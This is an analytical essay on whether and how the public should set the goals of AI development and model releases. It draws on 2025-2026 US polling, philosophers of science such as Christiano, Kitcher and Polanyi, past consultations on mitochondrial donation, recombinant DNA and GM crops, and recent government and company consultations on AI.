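Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an autumn 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports nearly the same split among 1,005 registered voters in January, although the pollsters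 asked about the use of AI rather than its development.

The polls provide less detail on whether the government should test or approve models before release. In June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 78% of 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, while 8% chose no regulation. But a person can favour standards and tests without wanting an official to have the power to block a finished model, especially one that narrowly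 fails.

People don't trust AI companies much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, people tended not to expect companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves, and they wanted companies and government to share the job (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

Voters don't trust the government much either. In Fox's January poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This may be why they disagree about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, on a poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, reports that 28% wanted the tech industry itself to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports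 on a May 2026 poll that let respondents name more than one party. In that poll, 54% said the industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility, and 51% said the federal government should.

Attitudes toward AI can be quite different outside the United States. Gallup reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although people in Western countries express high levels of worry. People can be optimistic about AI and still want strict rules, so this doesn't show that people elsewhere would favor releasing more. But it does make the boundary problem a practical one, because a worldwide vote might well produce a different policy from an American one, and an American majority for slowing down doesn't represent everyone a release affects.

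### AI in the November 2026 elections

Exit polls at the US midterm elections suggest that AI has become a major political issue. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC's poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good.

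These figures are weak evidence of public opinion on model releases. A voter may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or water use and have no view on who should approve a model. Sources also differ on what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres, while the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes state results, such as 55% in Ohio and 57% in Texas, as covering "AI and data centers".

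Voters could also call as many issues important as they liked. About nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). AI looks much less important when voters have to choose. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and a Gallup poll in which the subject came 10th out of 11. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%.

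Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in a January survey of 8,559 people, but AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, so it may not stay that low.

For now, a politician who votes against AI safety rules risks losing few votes over it, even if 80% or more of the public supports the rules. But a developer may care more about those rules than about anything else the legislature does. Voters also have trouble expressing their view through a party. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

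### How much the wording matters

The share of Americans who would stop AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers:

| Respondents chose between | Share who chose to stop | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| A pause, slower development, the current pace, or faster development | 30% | Quinnipiac, in El Balad |
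| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |

The 63% and 21% results are consistent if most people want AI to continue under rules and would accept a ban only if the alternative were no rules at all. In the Quinnipiac poll, the most popular choice, at 47%, was to slow development while its safety is assessed. An activist could still quote the 63% as a mandate for a ban, or a company could quote the 21% as a rejection of one.

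Answers to questions about danger depend just as much on wording. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, only 33% called the risk of human extinction high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone can reasonably worry about a risk they consider small, so the 73% figure doesn't show that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

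Many polls also leave out part of what people would have to give up. Most respondents in the CBS/YouGov survey wanted AI development to slow down, yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A government might not be able to do both. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, support for the fastest possible development rose 14 points to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, though half still preferred limits.

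Some of these opinions are probably weak. In a survey of 1,330 people in February and March by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, while only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated too little, too much or about the right amount. Americans seem fairly settled on wanting more rules, but much less settled on who should write them. Lack of interest in AI doesn't explain this well, since 68% of adults in a Gallup (2026) survey of 3,152 considered themselves somewhat or very knowledgeable about it, though people can misjudge their own knowledge.

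Deliberation might firm up these views or change them. Members of a citizens' panel hear evidence, question experts and argue with one another before they reach a conclusion, whereas someone answering a poll may be thinking about the subject for the first time. These surveys come closest to deliberation when they give respondents an argument before they answer. The AI Policy Institute presented regulation together with the case against it, and most people still chose mandatory standards. The China question moved opinion on speed further, but did not produce a majority for going as fast as possible. Support for some kind of limit therefore seems likely to survive a good debate. It is harder to predict what a panel would decide about a particular release, such as a model that could find thousands of software flaws both for a hospital's technicians and for people trying to break into its systems.

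## Can the public set a technology's goals without directing the research?

A citizens' panel could discuss a model that finds software flaws without knowing how to train one. Its members could say how much extra danger to hospitals they would accept in return for faster repairs, and leave engineers to measure and reduce that danger. Several philosophers have proposed a general division of labour like this, in which citizens choose the aims and the acceptable risks and experts choose the means.

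### Citizens in the driver's seat

In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) argues that citizens should choose a society's basic aims. These include what it values for its own sake, how it trades one value against another, and what the state may not do in pursuing those aims. He reasons that most people, with a job and a household, lack the time to judge policy in detail, but they learn a good deal about their own values and interests from everyday life.

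Political parties and campaign groups propose competing sets of aims, and citizens choose among them at elections. Legislators bargain until some combination of aims has a majority, then start turning it into law, and officials work out the details. Experts advise on what will work, what the consequences will be and which aims conflict. With AI, one party might prioritize faster medical research and another protection from cyberattacks. Experts would advise the winning party on how far it could achieve both.

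Politicians who don't understand the science may ignore it or be fooled. Christiano answers that people with overlapping knowledge can pass it along. An economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to voters. Some content gets lost at each step, and the politician often can't say why one theory is better than another. But she can find out which theories have substantial support among experts, and Christiano thinks she may legitimately act on any of those. Rival parties have their own experts who are keen to expose mistakes, and an expert who defends a bad policy risks her reputation.

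Citizens also influence the research itself by telling researchers which problems matter, and their experience can show that a theory is wrong. If hospital technicians keep seeing attacks that safety testers concluded a model couldn't help with, the testers should want to know. Citizens don't vote on theories, though, because theories reflect particular interests much less than the choice of aims does.

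Christiano presents this as a way a democracy can work, and he admits that the evidence is incomplete. The scheme requires parties and interest groups to represent every part of society, and he thinks today's don't. Frontier AI also makes the experts' role harder. A few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, so outside experts often can't check it, and the insiders who could may lose their jobs if they speak out.

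### Kitcher's ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher set a more demanding standard. He calls science "well-ordered" when it pursues the problems that an ideal conversation among all human points of view would choose. Jamieson (2002), in *Science's Social Responsibility*, summarises the version in Kitcher's 2001 book, *Science, Truth, and Democracy*:

1. People with different preferences learn about the options and revise what they want, out of respect for one another's preferences.
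2. They agree which issues they want research to address and how much each one matters.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success.
4. A disinterested arbitrator draws up several possible research agendas from this information.
5. The deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the community's wishes.

Kitcher described the conversation somewhat differently in 2011, according to *Well-Ordered Philosophy?* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide, 2013). Scientists first tutor the deliberators, who then compare their preferences and adjust them. Next, the deliberators consider the consequences for their own society, other countries and future generations, with help from expert witnesses. If the experts disagree, the deliberators see the rival forecasts, the reasons for each and the forecasters' track records. Finally, they try to reach a consensus.

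Kitcher meant this as a middle way between "vulgar democracy", in which research follows whatever people happen to want, and rule by scientists or their funders. But he didn't expect anyone to hold the conversation, and thought that a vast imitation of it among ordinary people would probably be a very bad idea. He wanted institutions whose choices would roughly match those of the ideal deliberators.

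Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's ideal deliberators would choose. The philosopher John Rawls gave his imaginary deliberators a short list of principles to choose from and hid their own circumstances from them, yet philosophers still disagree about what they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators have to draw up an entire research programme on behalf of everyone alive and people not yet born. Kitcher thinks some conclusions are clear, for example that medical research must not neglect diseases that mainly affect poor people. That is plausible, but most people would accept it without the ideal conversation.

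Jamieson suspects that Kitcher expected the deliberators to share his own tastes, since the procedure would let them give up particle physics to fight ageing. Keren (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that we have no reason to adopt Kitcher's ideal, because the usual arguments for democracy don't support it.

The standard is also easy to abuse, because a company could announce that well-informed citizens would have approved its release, and no one could prove otherwise. Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, finds the ideal a poor guide to commercial research, which produces nearly all frontier AI. Kitcher's practical suggestion is to hold deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public hears evidence and discusses it before giving its views. These polls are more useful than an imaginary panel because real participants can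 give a company an answer it doesn't want.

### What Polanyi's argument rules out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that outsiders who tried to steer research would do harm, however good their intentions. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a separate share of the pieces, they make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any share fit together. They do best working on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that each can respond whenever someone else fits a piece. Polanyi thought that under a single authority, the group would achieve no more than the person in charge could alone. Scientists coordinate in the same way as the helpers who share a puzzle, by reading one another's results and choosing their own next problem.

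Polanyi thought outsiders can't choose better because nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

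Polanyi also described an attempt at central guidance in 1945, when the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to identify neglected subjects. After a year of committee work, the Society singled out seven new schools of research, but the universities seem to have taken little notice. One ineffective survey is weak evidence that guidance can't work. The bomb is also an awkward example for Polanyi because, although relativity came from free inquiry, a government project with a fixed goal built the bomb. He allowed for such cases by saying that scientists may willingly take on public tasks in an emergency.

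If Polanyi is right, neither a ministry nor a citizens' panel should pick the problems that basic science works on. His argument leaves a good deal open:

- **Stopping a line of research.** He thought a society could halt whole branches of science, as the Soviet Union did with genetics for 25 years. He regarded this as destructive, but didn't think it impossible.
- **Industrial and government laboratories.** He explicitly set their work aside. As Fehér explains, Polanyi distinguished pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. Training a model in order to sell it is much closer to the second.
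- **The use of results.** A rule against selling a product doesn't tell scientists what to study next.
- **Public funding.** He didn't mind whether the money came from the state, as long as scientific opinion guided where it went.

Frontier developers don't fit the jigsaw analogy well. It requires everyone to see the puzzle, but developers keep much of their work secret, and their managers decide what many of the researchers work on. Polanyi's argument does give a reason for openness, because outside researchers can't build on a model that a company withholds, which slows safety research as well as other work. The public would have to count this as a disadvantage of restricting release. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

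Polanyi wanted to give the popular will no part in the pursuit of excellence, but his explanation of how scientists agree is close to Christiano's chain. No scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge some neighbouring fields, and common standards spread through these overlaps. Christiano extends the chain to politicians and voters. Polanyi ends it sooner because the public can't take part in making discoveries. That is true, but people can decide what risks to accept from a discovery without having helped to make it.

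### How much evidence is enough?

A more serious objection to the division of labour is that aims and means can't be fully separated. Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, so a scientist may accept one that is false or reject one that is true, which philosophers call "inductive risk". Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, trace the argument to Richard Rudner in 1953 and Heather Douglas in 2000. Both held that the amount of evidence a scientist should demand depends partly on how bad each error would be. If they are right, an expert who declares the evidence sufficient has made a value judgement, which the division of labour leaves to citizens.

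Suppose that 1,000 models come up for release and that 100 of them would seriously help attackers. A regulator tests each model's hacking ability and blocks those that score above a cut-off. Some dangerous models score low and are released, while some harmless ones score high and are blocked. The table uses invented numbers and counts each needless block as one unit of harm.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked | Total harm if a dangerous release is 2 times as bad as a needless block | 10 times as bad | 50 times as bad |
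|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 270 | 274 | 290 | **370** |
| Middle | 10 | 90 | 110 | **190** | 590 |
| Lenient | 30 | 9 | **69** | 309 | 1,509 |

The regulator can't choose a cut-off from the test results alone. The lenient one is best if a dangerous release is less than about four times as bad as a needless block, and the strict one is best if it is more than about 22 times as bad. A tester who picks the middle cut-off because it is standard practice has in effect assumed a ratio between those two. A more accurate test would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to choose a cut-off.

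The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let somebody else decide. A tester could likewise hand over the scores and error rates without a verdict. This is good practice, but it doesn't remove the problem, because settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. Douglas showed that such judgements start much earlier. In studies of the pollutant dioxin, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. In an AI test, somebody has to decide whether a half-working attack counts as a success, and how long to keep trying to get a better one from the model.

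A better reply is that the public can set the trade-off and experts can apply it. Irzık and Kurtulmus compare this to financial advice. A cautious investor has some reason to listen to any competent adviser, but more reason to follow one who is also cautious. They conclude that when public welfare is at stake, people can fully trust scientists only if the scientists weigh the two errors as the public would and people have good reason to believe that they do. Similarly, Brown explains in his review of Kitcher's later book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, that Kitcher wants the judgement that a result is "true enough" to pass the test of an ideal conversation too.

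In the example, a panel that knew nothing about testing might decide that a dangerous release is ten times as bad as a needless block, and the testers would then use the middle cut-off. But the right cut-off also depends on how common dangerous models are, which the panel can't know. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, testers applying the same ratio would use the lenient cut-off. Experts have few past disasters to learn from, so their estimates of how many models are dangerous are partly guesswork. A tester who disliked the panel's ratio could cancel it out by assuming that danger is rare. The reply therefore works only if testers publish their assumptions and someone independent can check them. A panel also can't rule on every half-working attack, but it could cover many of them with a general instruction to count doubtful cases as successes.

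### Mitochondrial donation in the United Kingdom

Britain's decision to allow mitochondrial donation shows how this division can work over many years. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child inherits a tiny amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter can pass on to her own children.

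British law prohibited clinics from implanting eggs or embryos with altered DNA. In 2008 Parliament allowed an exception to be added later for serious mitochondrial disease, if both Houses approved the details. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then assembled a panel of scientists, which published reviews in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for more experiments before any clinic used them. This finding did not show that the techniques were safe, so somebody still had to decide whether the evidence was enough.

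In 2012, the HFEA ran a public dialogue at the government's request. It held workshops where members of the public learned about the techniques and discussed them, along with a representative survey, open meetings, a patient focus group and a questionnaire open to anyone. In 2013 it told ministers that there was broad support for the treatment, as long as it was safe enough and carefully regulated. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, had reached a similar conclusion in its own review.

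The government published draft regulations in 2014. On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the final version by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed on 24 February by 280 to 48. Members of Parliament voted according to conscience rather than party instructions.

Even after these votes, a clinic needs a specific licence, and the HFEA must then approve each patient before treatment. After a fourth scientific review in 2016 recommended cautious use, the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and approved its first patients in 2018. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies, and that all the babies were developing normally and had at most low levels of their mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA.

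| Question | Who answered it |
|---|---|
| May doctors change DNA that children will inherit, to prevent this kind of disease? | Parliament, after the public dialogue |
| How well do the techniques work, and what could go wrong? | Researchers and the scientific panel |
| Is the evidence good enough to start? | The panel advised; Parliament and then the HFEA decided |
| Which clinics may offer the treatment? | The HFEA |
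| Which patients may have it? | The HFEA, case by case, if the patient wants it |

Parliament did restrict the means by allowing only two techniques in the regulations. But the researchers could still improve them. In 2016 the Newcastle group reported a version of one technique in which they transferred the DNA several hours earlier than before.

Opponents criticised the process as well as the treatment. Campaign groups such as Human Genetics Alert objected that the HFEA had reported broad support even though its open questionnaire drew much opposition. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people with strong views are the most likely to fill in an open questionnaire. The workshops and survey were better guides to general opinion. The government's 2014 consultation is harder to defend as a way of setting aims, because it asked how to allow the treatment, not whether to. Critics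 also objected to the government's claim that the techniques weren't genetic modification, which relied on a definition covering only the DNA in the cell nucleus. This matters because people can't properly choose an aim if officials describe it in misleading terms. Members of the Commons had only about 90 minutes to debate the regulations and couldn't amend them. The public learned of the first births in 2023, after a freedom-of-information request by the *Guardian*, and critics complained of secrecy.

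American legislators had much the same science available but chose differently. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such treatments. The difference is hard to explain by the evidence alone, which suggests that the two legislatures were deciding about aims.

The British process had advantages that AI lacks. The treatment was illegal until Parliament acted, a specialist regulator already existed, and only a few dozen patients were waiting. But seventeen years passed between the 2008 law and the report of the births, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. The public would therefore have to set its goals for AI in advance, for whole classes of models.

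### How AI researchers see the public

Many AI researchers haven't thought of setting a technology's goals as the public's role. For his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Many were reacting to OpenAI's 2019 decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. He found four views of how science relates to society that conflicted with OpenAI's approach.

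Some researchers saw themselves as producers of knowledge, which they thought almost always benefits society. People who hold this view see no need for the public to set limits. When Shevlane asked a senior researcher what he would do with a model he believed was harmful on balance, the researcher said he couldn't think of such a case. Shevlane objects that a model is a tool as well as a piece of knowledge, and that its makers often don't understand how it works.

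Others argued that scientists are powerless and that society determines what a technology does. One said that even a pen can stab someone in the eye. Researchers at the software company Salesforce made a more careful version of the argument. They said developers largely cannot control what happens after a model is released, because adapting one takes so little money. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting a similar model, BERT, to a new task cost about $3. Shevlane reports that an OpenAI employee drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of figures. The employee reasoned that if few organisations can afford to train a model but almost anyone can adapt it, the original developer's decision to release it is the best chance to influence its use. Under the Salesforce view, the public could set aims for the model only after its release, when that chance had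 passed.

A third group saw society as a threat to science. They worried that exaggerated news stories would lead to disappointment and a collapse in funding, and some criticised OpenAI for briefing journalists about GPT-2's dangers. Researchers have good reason to correct hype, but if they also play down how fast the technology is advancing, voters will choose goals for a weaker technology than the one that exists.

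In the fourth view, society takes part in the decision. This is the closest to Christiano's and Kitcher's views, but Shevlane's example is discouraging. When Salesforce released its language model CTRL in 2019, it said that experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, had reviewed the release in advance and drawn on values from across society. But the Partnership's staff had given the company a list of questions to consider. They didn't consult the Partnership's member organisations or recommend releasing the model. Salesforce answered the questions in private and told Shevlane that its answers were confidential. He calls this "private, structured self-reflection". It has the same weakness as Kitcher's imaginary panel, because the company spoke for the public without consulting it.

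These interviews don't show how common each view is today, because they are several years old and Shevlane chose people for what they could explain.

### Which questions about AI are for the public?

Some questions about AI are mostly about aims and others are mostly technical, but many have a part for each side.

| Question | The public's part | The experts' part |
|---|---|---|
| What should AI be for? | Which benefits to put first, and which uses to rule out | What is feasible, and at what cost |
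| How much risk is tolerable? | How much added danger to accept, and for what benefit | How much danger a particular model adds |
| Who should get access? | Whether hospitals, for example, should get a hacking model before everyone else | How to check who users are and prevent leaks |
| Which architecture and training method? | Usually nothing | Nearly everything |
| How should a test work? | Which harms it has to cover | The tasks, the scoring and the error rates |
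| What is the pass mark? | How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm | Where that puts the mark |
| How closely should a developer monitor users? | How much privacy to give up for safety | What monitoring would catch |

At present, companies make many of the decisions about goals that this approach would leave to the public. For example, OpenAI set a threshold for severe harm that a disaster killing 500 people would not meet. Its staff needed technical knowledge to say which harms are possible, but they could not derive the threshold from that knowledge. How a model should behave in use is also partly a question of goals, and some developers have asked for public input on it.

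A technical choice can become a public matter if it affects people outside the laboratory. For example, one training method might make a model slightly more capable but much harder to monitor. Voters' representatives can require that monitors catch a certain share of dangerous behaviour, and leave developers to find the cheapest way to achieve it. This rule would influence research, since companies would put more work into monitoring, but it wouldn't be the kind of direction Polanyi warned about, in which people are assigned a problem or a method.

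Experts may also claim authority over questions outside their expertise. Shevlane cites the historian Benjamin Hurlbut's criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Hurlbut argued that they reduced broad questions about the public good to narrow ones about laboratory safety, which they were the obvious people to answer. Many AI researchers similarly treated the danger of GPT-2 as a question about whether software could detect machine-written text, and they wanted access to the model to study this. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that such researchers could help a lot with detection, but had no idea how someone might use the model to bring down a government in East Africa. OpenAI consulted disinformation specialists about that kind of misuse.

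## What does consultation change?

OpenAI chose which disinformation specialists to ask about GPT-2 and was free to ignore their answers. In most consultations, an organisation similarly asks outsiders for their views but keeps the decision. Consultation can still change what happens, as a city council in Massachusetts showed in the 1970s. But the organisation has to ask before it has decided, and it helps a great deal if somebody can force it to respond.

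### Four ways to ask

In a written comment process, an agency publishes a proposal or a list of questions, and anyone may reply by a deadline. Staff sort the replies, and the agency then announces what it will do. A US agency issuing a binding rule usually has to answer the significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency doesn't. An agency that is only writing a report has no such duty, nor does a company that invites comments on its own document.

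Multi-stakeholder drafting goes further, because outsiders work on the text itself. The organisers invite companies, researchers and campaign groups, and appoint chairs. The chairs circulate a draft, collect objections and revise it, usually several times, before somebody with authority approves the result.

The organisers of a citizens' panel invite thousands of randomly chosen people. They then select a group from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Members hear evidence, discuss it in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion. The ban ended because parliament then called a referendum, in which voters approved its repeal in 2018.

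Companies' own consultations are newer. The company picks the topic and usually pays a survey firm to find participants, who vote, rank answers or write comments. The company's researchers turn these responses into proposed rules, and its managers decide which to adopt.

| Form | Who takes part | Typical question | Who has to answer | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comment | Anyone who hears about it, often organisations | What is wrong with this proposal? | An agency making a rule; otherwise nobody | No |
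| Multi-stakeholder drafting | Organisations and experts who register or receive an invitation | What should the text say? | The chairs, in their next draft | Only those who sign, unless a law adopts the text |
| Citizens' panel | Residents chosen by lot | What should we do about this problem? | Whoever set up the panel, if they promised to | Rarely |
| Company exercise | A recruited sample, or the company's users | How should the product behave? | Nobody | No |

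### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programmes and saw many meetings that left residents with no more power than before. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sorts forms of participation into eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or to treat their objections as the problem. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called "tokenism". People can learn what officials plan and say what they think, and placation gives a few of them seats on a board, but officials can still overrule them. Citizens share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

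A simple way to apply the ladder is to ask whether participants could have obtained a result the organiser disliked. If they couldn't, they had no power, though they may have enjoyed the event and learned from it.

Arnstein's ladder measures only formal power, so it leaves out the influence of advice that officials would find hard to reject. It also implies that higher rungs are better, though citizens have no reason to want control over how a hacking test is scored. And Arnstein was writing about poor neighbourhoods facing a city hall, where it was fairly clear who the citizens were. That is less clear when a company releases a model worldwide, and handing control to whoever takes part would not give the public control.

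### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought it dangerous, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, publicly supported them. After two public hearings the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. Meanwhile the city manager appointed eight residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a former mayor.

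The board had to judge whether the research would endanger public health in the city. Over about four months, its members heard scientists from both sides and staged a trial-style debate with themselves as the jury. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under new federal guidelines, with some additional safeguards and a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February. The city's ordinance applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, whereas the federal guidelines covered only federally funded research.

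Harvard got its laboratory, but later than it wanted and under closer supervision. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge. Some people credit the ordinance for giving these companies clear rules, though the companies would probably have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT.

The board ranks no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder, since the council could have ignored its report. Its actual influence was greater because the council had the power to legislate and had said it was waiting for the board's advice, and Harvard was holding off until the city decided. The question was also narrow enough for eight busy people to master, but this meant the board did not decide whether scientists ought to be altering genes at all.

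### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In 2003, the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board ran at a cost of about £500,000. In workshops, members of the public first identified the issues that mattered to them. Over six weeks in June and July, people then held more than 600 meetings and sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. The board also recruited 77 people who had shown no particular interest in the subject. They met twice, with two weeks in between to research it themselves.

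More than half of the people who filled in a form said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. But people with strong views were more likely to attend the open meetings. When Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed a representative sample of 1,363 people soon afterwards, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The questions differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the open meetings clearly made the country look more decided than it was. The recruited group's views are harder to dismiss, and its members became more worried as they learned more, although they also came to see some possible benefits, for example in medicine.

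Ministers had promised to take account of the debate and publish a response, but not to follow its conclusions. In March 2004 they rejected a general ban and approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions. They opposed the beet and oilseed rape tested in large field trials because the trials had shown harm to wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, dropped it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

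Opponents of GM crops therefore got much of what they wanted, but only a little of that was due to the debate. Ministers decided which crops to allow using the field trials, whose results came out after the meetings had ended. European law also limited their power to refuse a crop merely because people disliked it. The debate may have made ministers stricter about the conditions they set. It could hardly have done more, because its organisers collected views on GM crops in general, while ministers had to decide about particular crops on scientific grounds.

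The 2012 public dialogue on mitochondrial donation was more like the Cambridge case, because it concerned a specific treatment and Parliament had to vote on it.

### Governments ask about AI

The clearest example of consultation about releasing AI models came from a government. In February 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, acting on an order from President Biden, asked for comments on open-weight models, including whether the government should restrict their release. It allowed about 30 days and received 332 comments from companies, researchers, campaign groups and individuals. In July it advised against restricting the open-weight models then available, because it saw too little evidence to justify it. It proposed that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

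It is hard to tell how much the comments mattered. The agency discussed many of them in its report, but nobody knows what it would have recommended without them. Companies that published their models' weights, such as Meta, had more reason to comment than most people. The report's recommendations were not binding, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the report.

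The European Union gave outsiders a larger role when it drew up its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined in September 2024 and split into four working groups under independent chairs. The chairs published three drafts between November and March, took comments on each, and delivered the final code in July 2025.

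This consultation was partly about release. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assess a model's most serious risks and to go ahead only if they find those risks acceptable. The drafters let companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so developers still decide how strict this condition is.

Not everyone had the same access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers got their own workshops. Civil rights groups also lost an argument over which risks the code should cover. The first draft required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but by the third draft developers only had to consider it. Industry didn't win everything either, and Meta disliked the final code enough to refuse to sign it.

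### Companies ask about behaviour

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-documented company consultation. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, learns partly from a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic's staff had written. The two organisations wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to vote on rules for a chatbot or propose new ones. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had been confused. That is understandable, but it excluded the people who knew least about a technology that might still affect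 them.

The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they judged out of scope, which left 275. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They took statements in order from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach if about 85% of each group agreed with it.

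*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises this as a kind of majority rule, but it appears to be stricter than that. If 90% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one like a statement, its score is 0.54 and it fails, although nearly 80% of all participants support it. The more serious problem is that such a filter removes statements on which people disagree. The organisers dropped one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that did the opposite, both for lack of consensus. A constitution made this way contains what people already agree on, and gives little help with the conflicts that a public process might have been most useful for settling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

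Researchers trained two small test models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. Nobody had a way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, is unusually frank about the judgement calls. Anthropic trained both models on the same set of prompts and thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The account also reproduces a few of the statements that moderators removed, including one that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. Of the published examples, this came closest to a view about release because it concerned who should get access.

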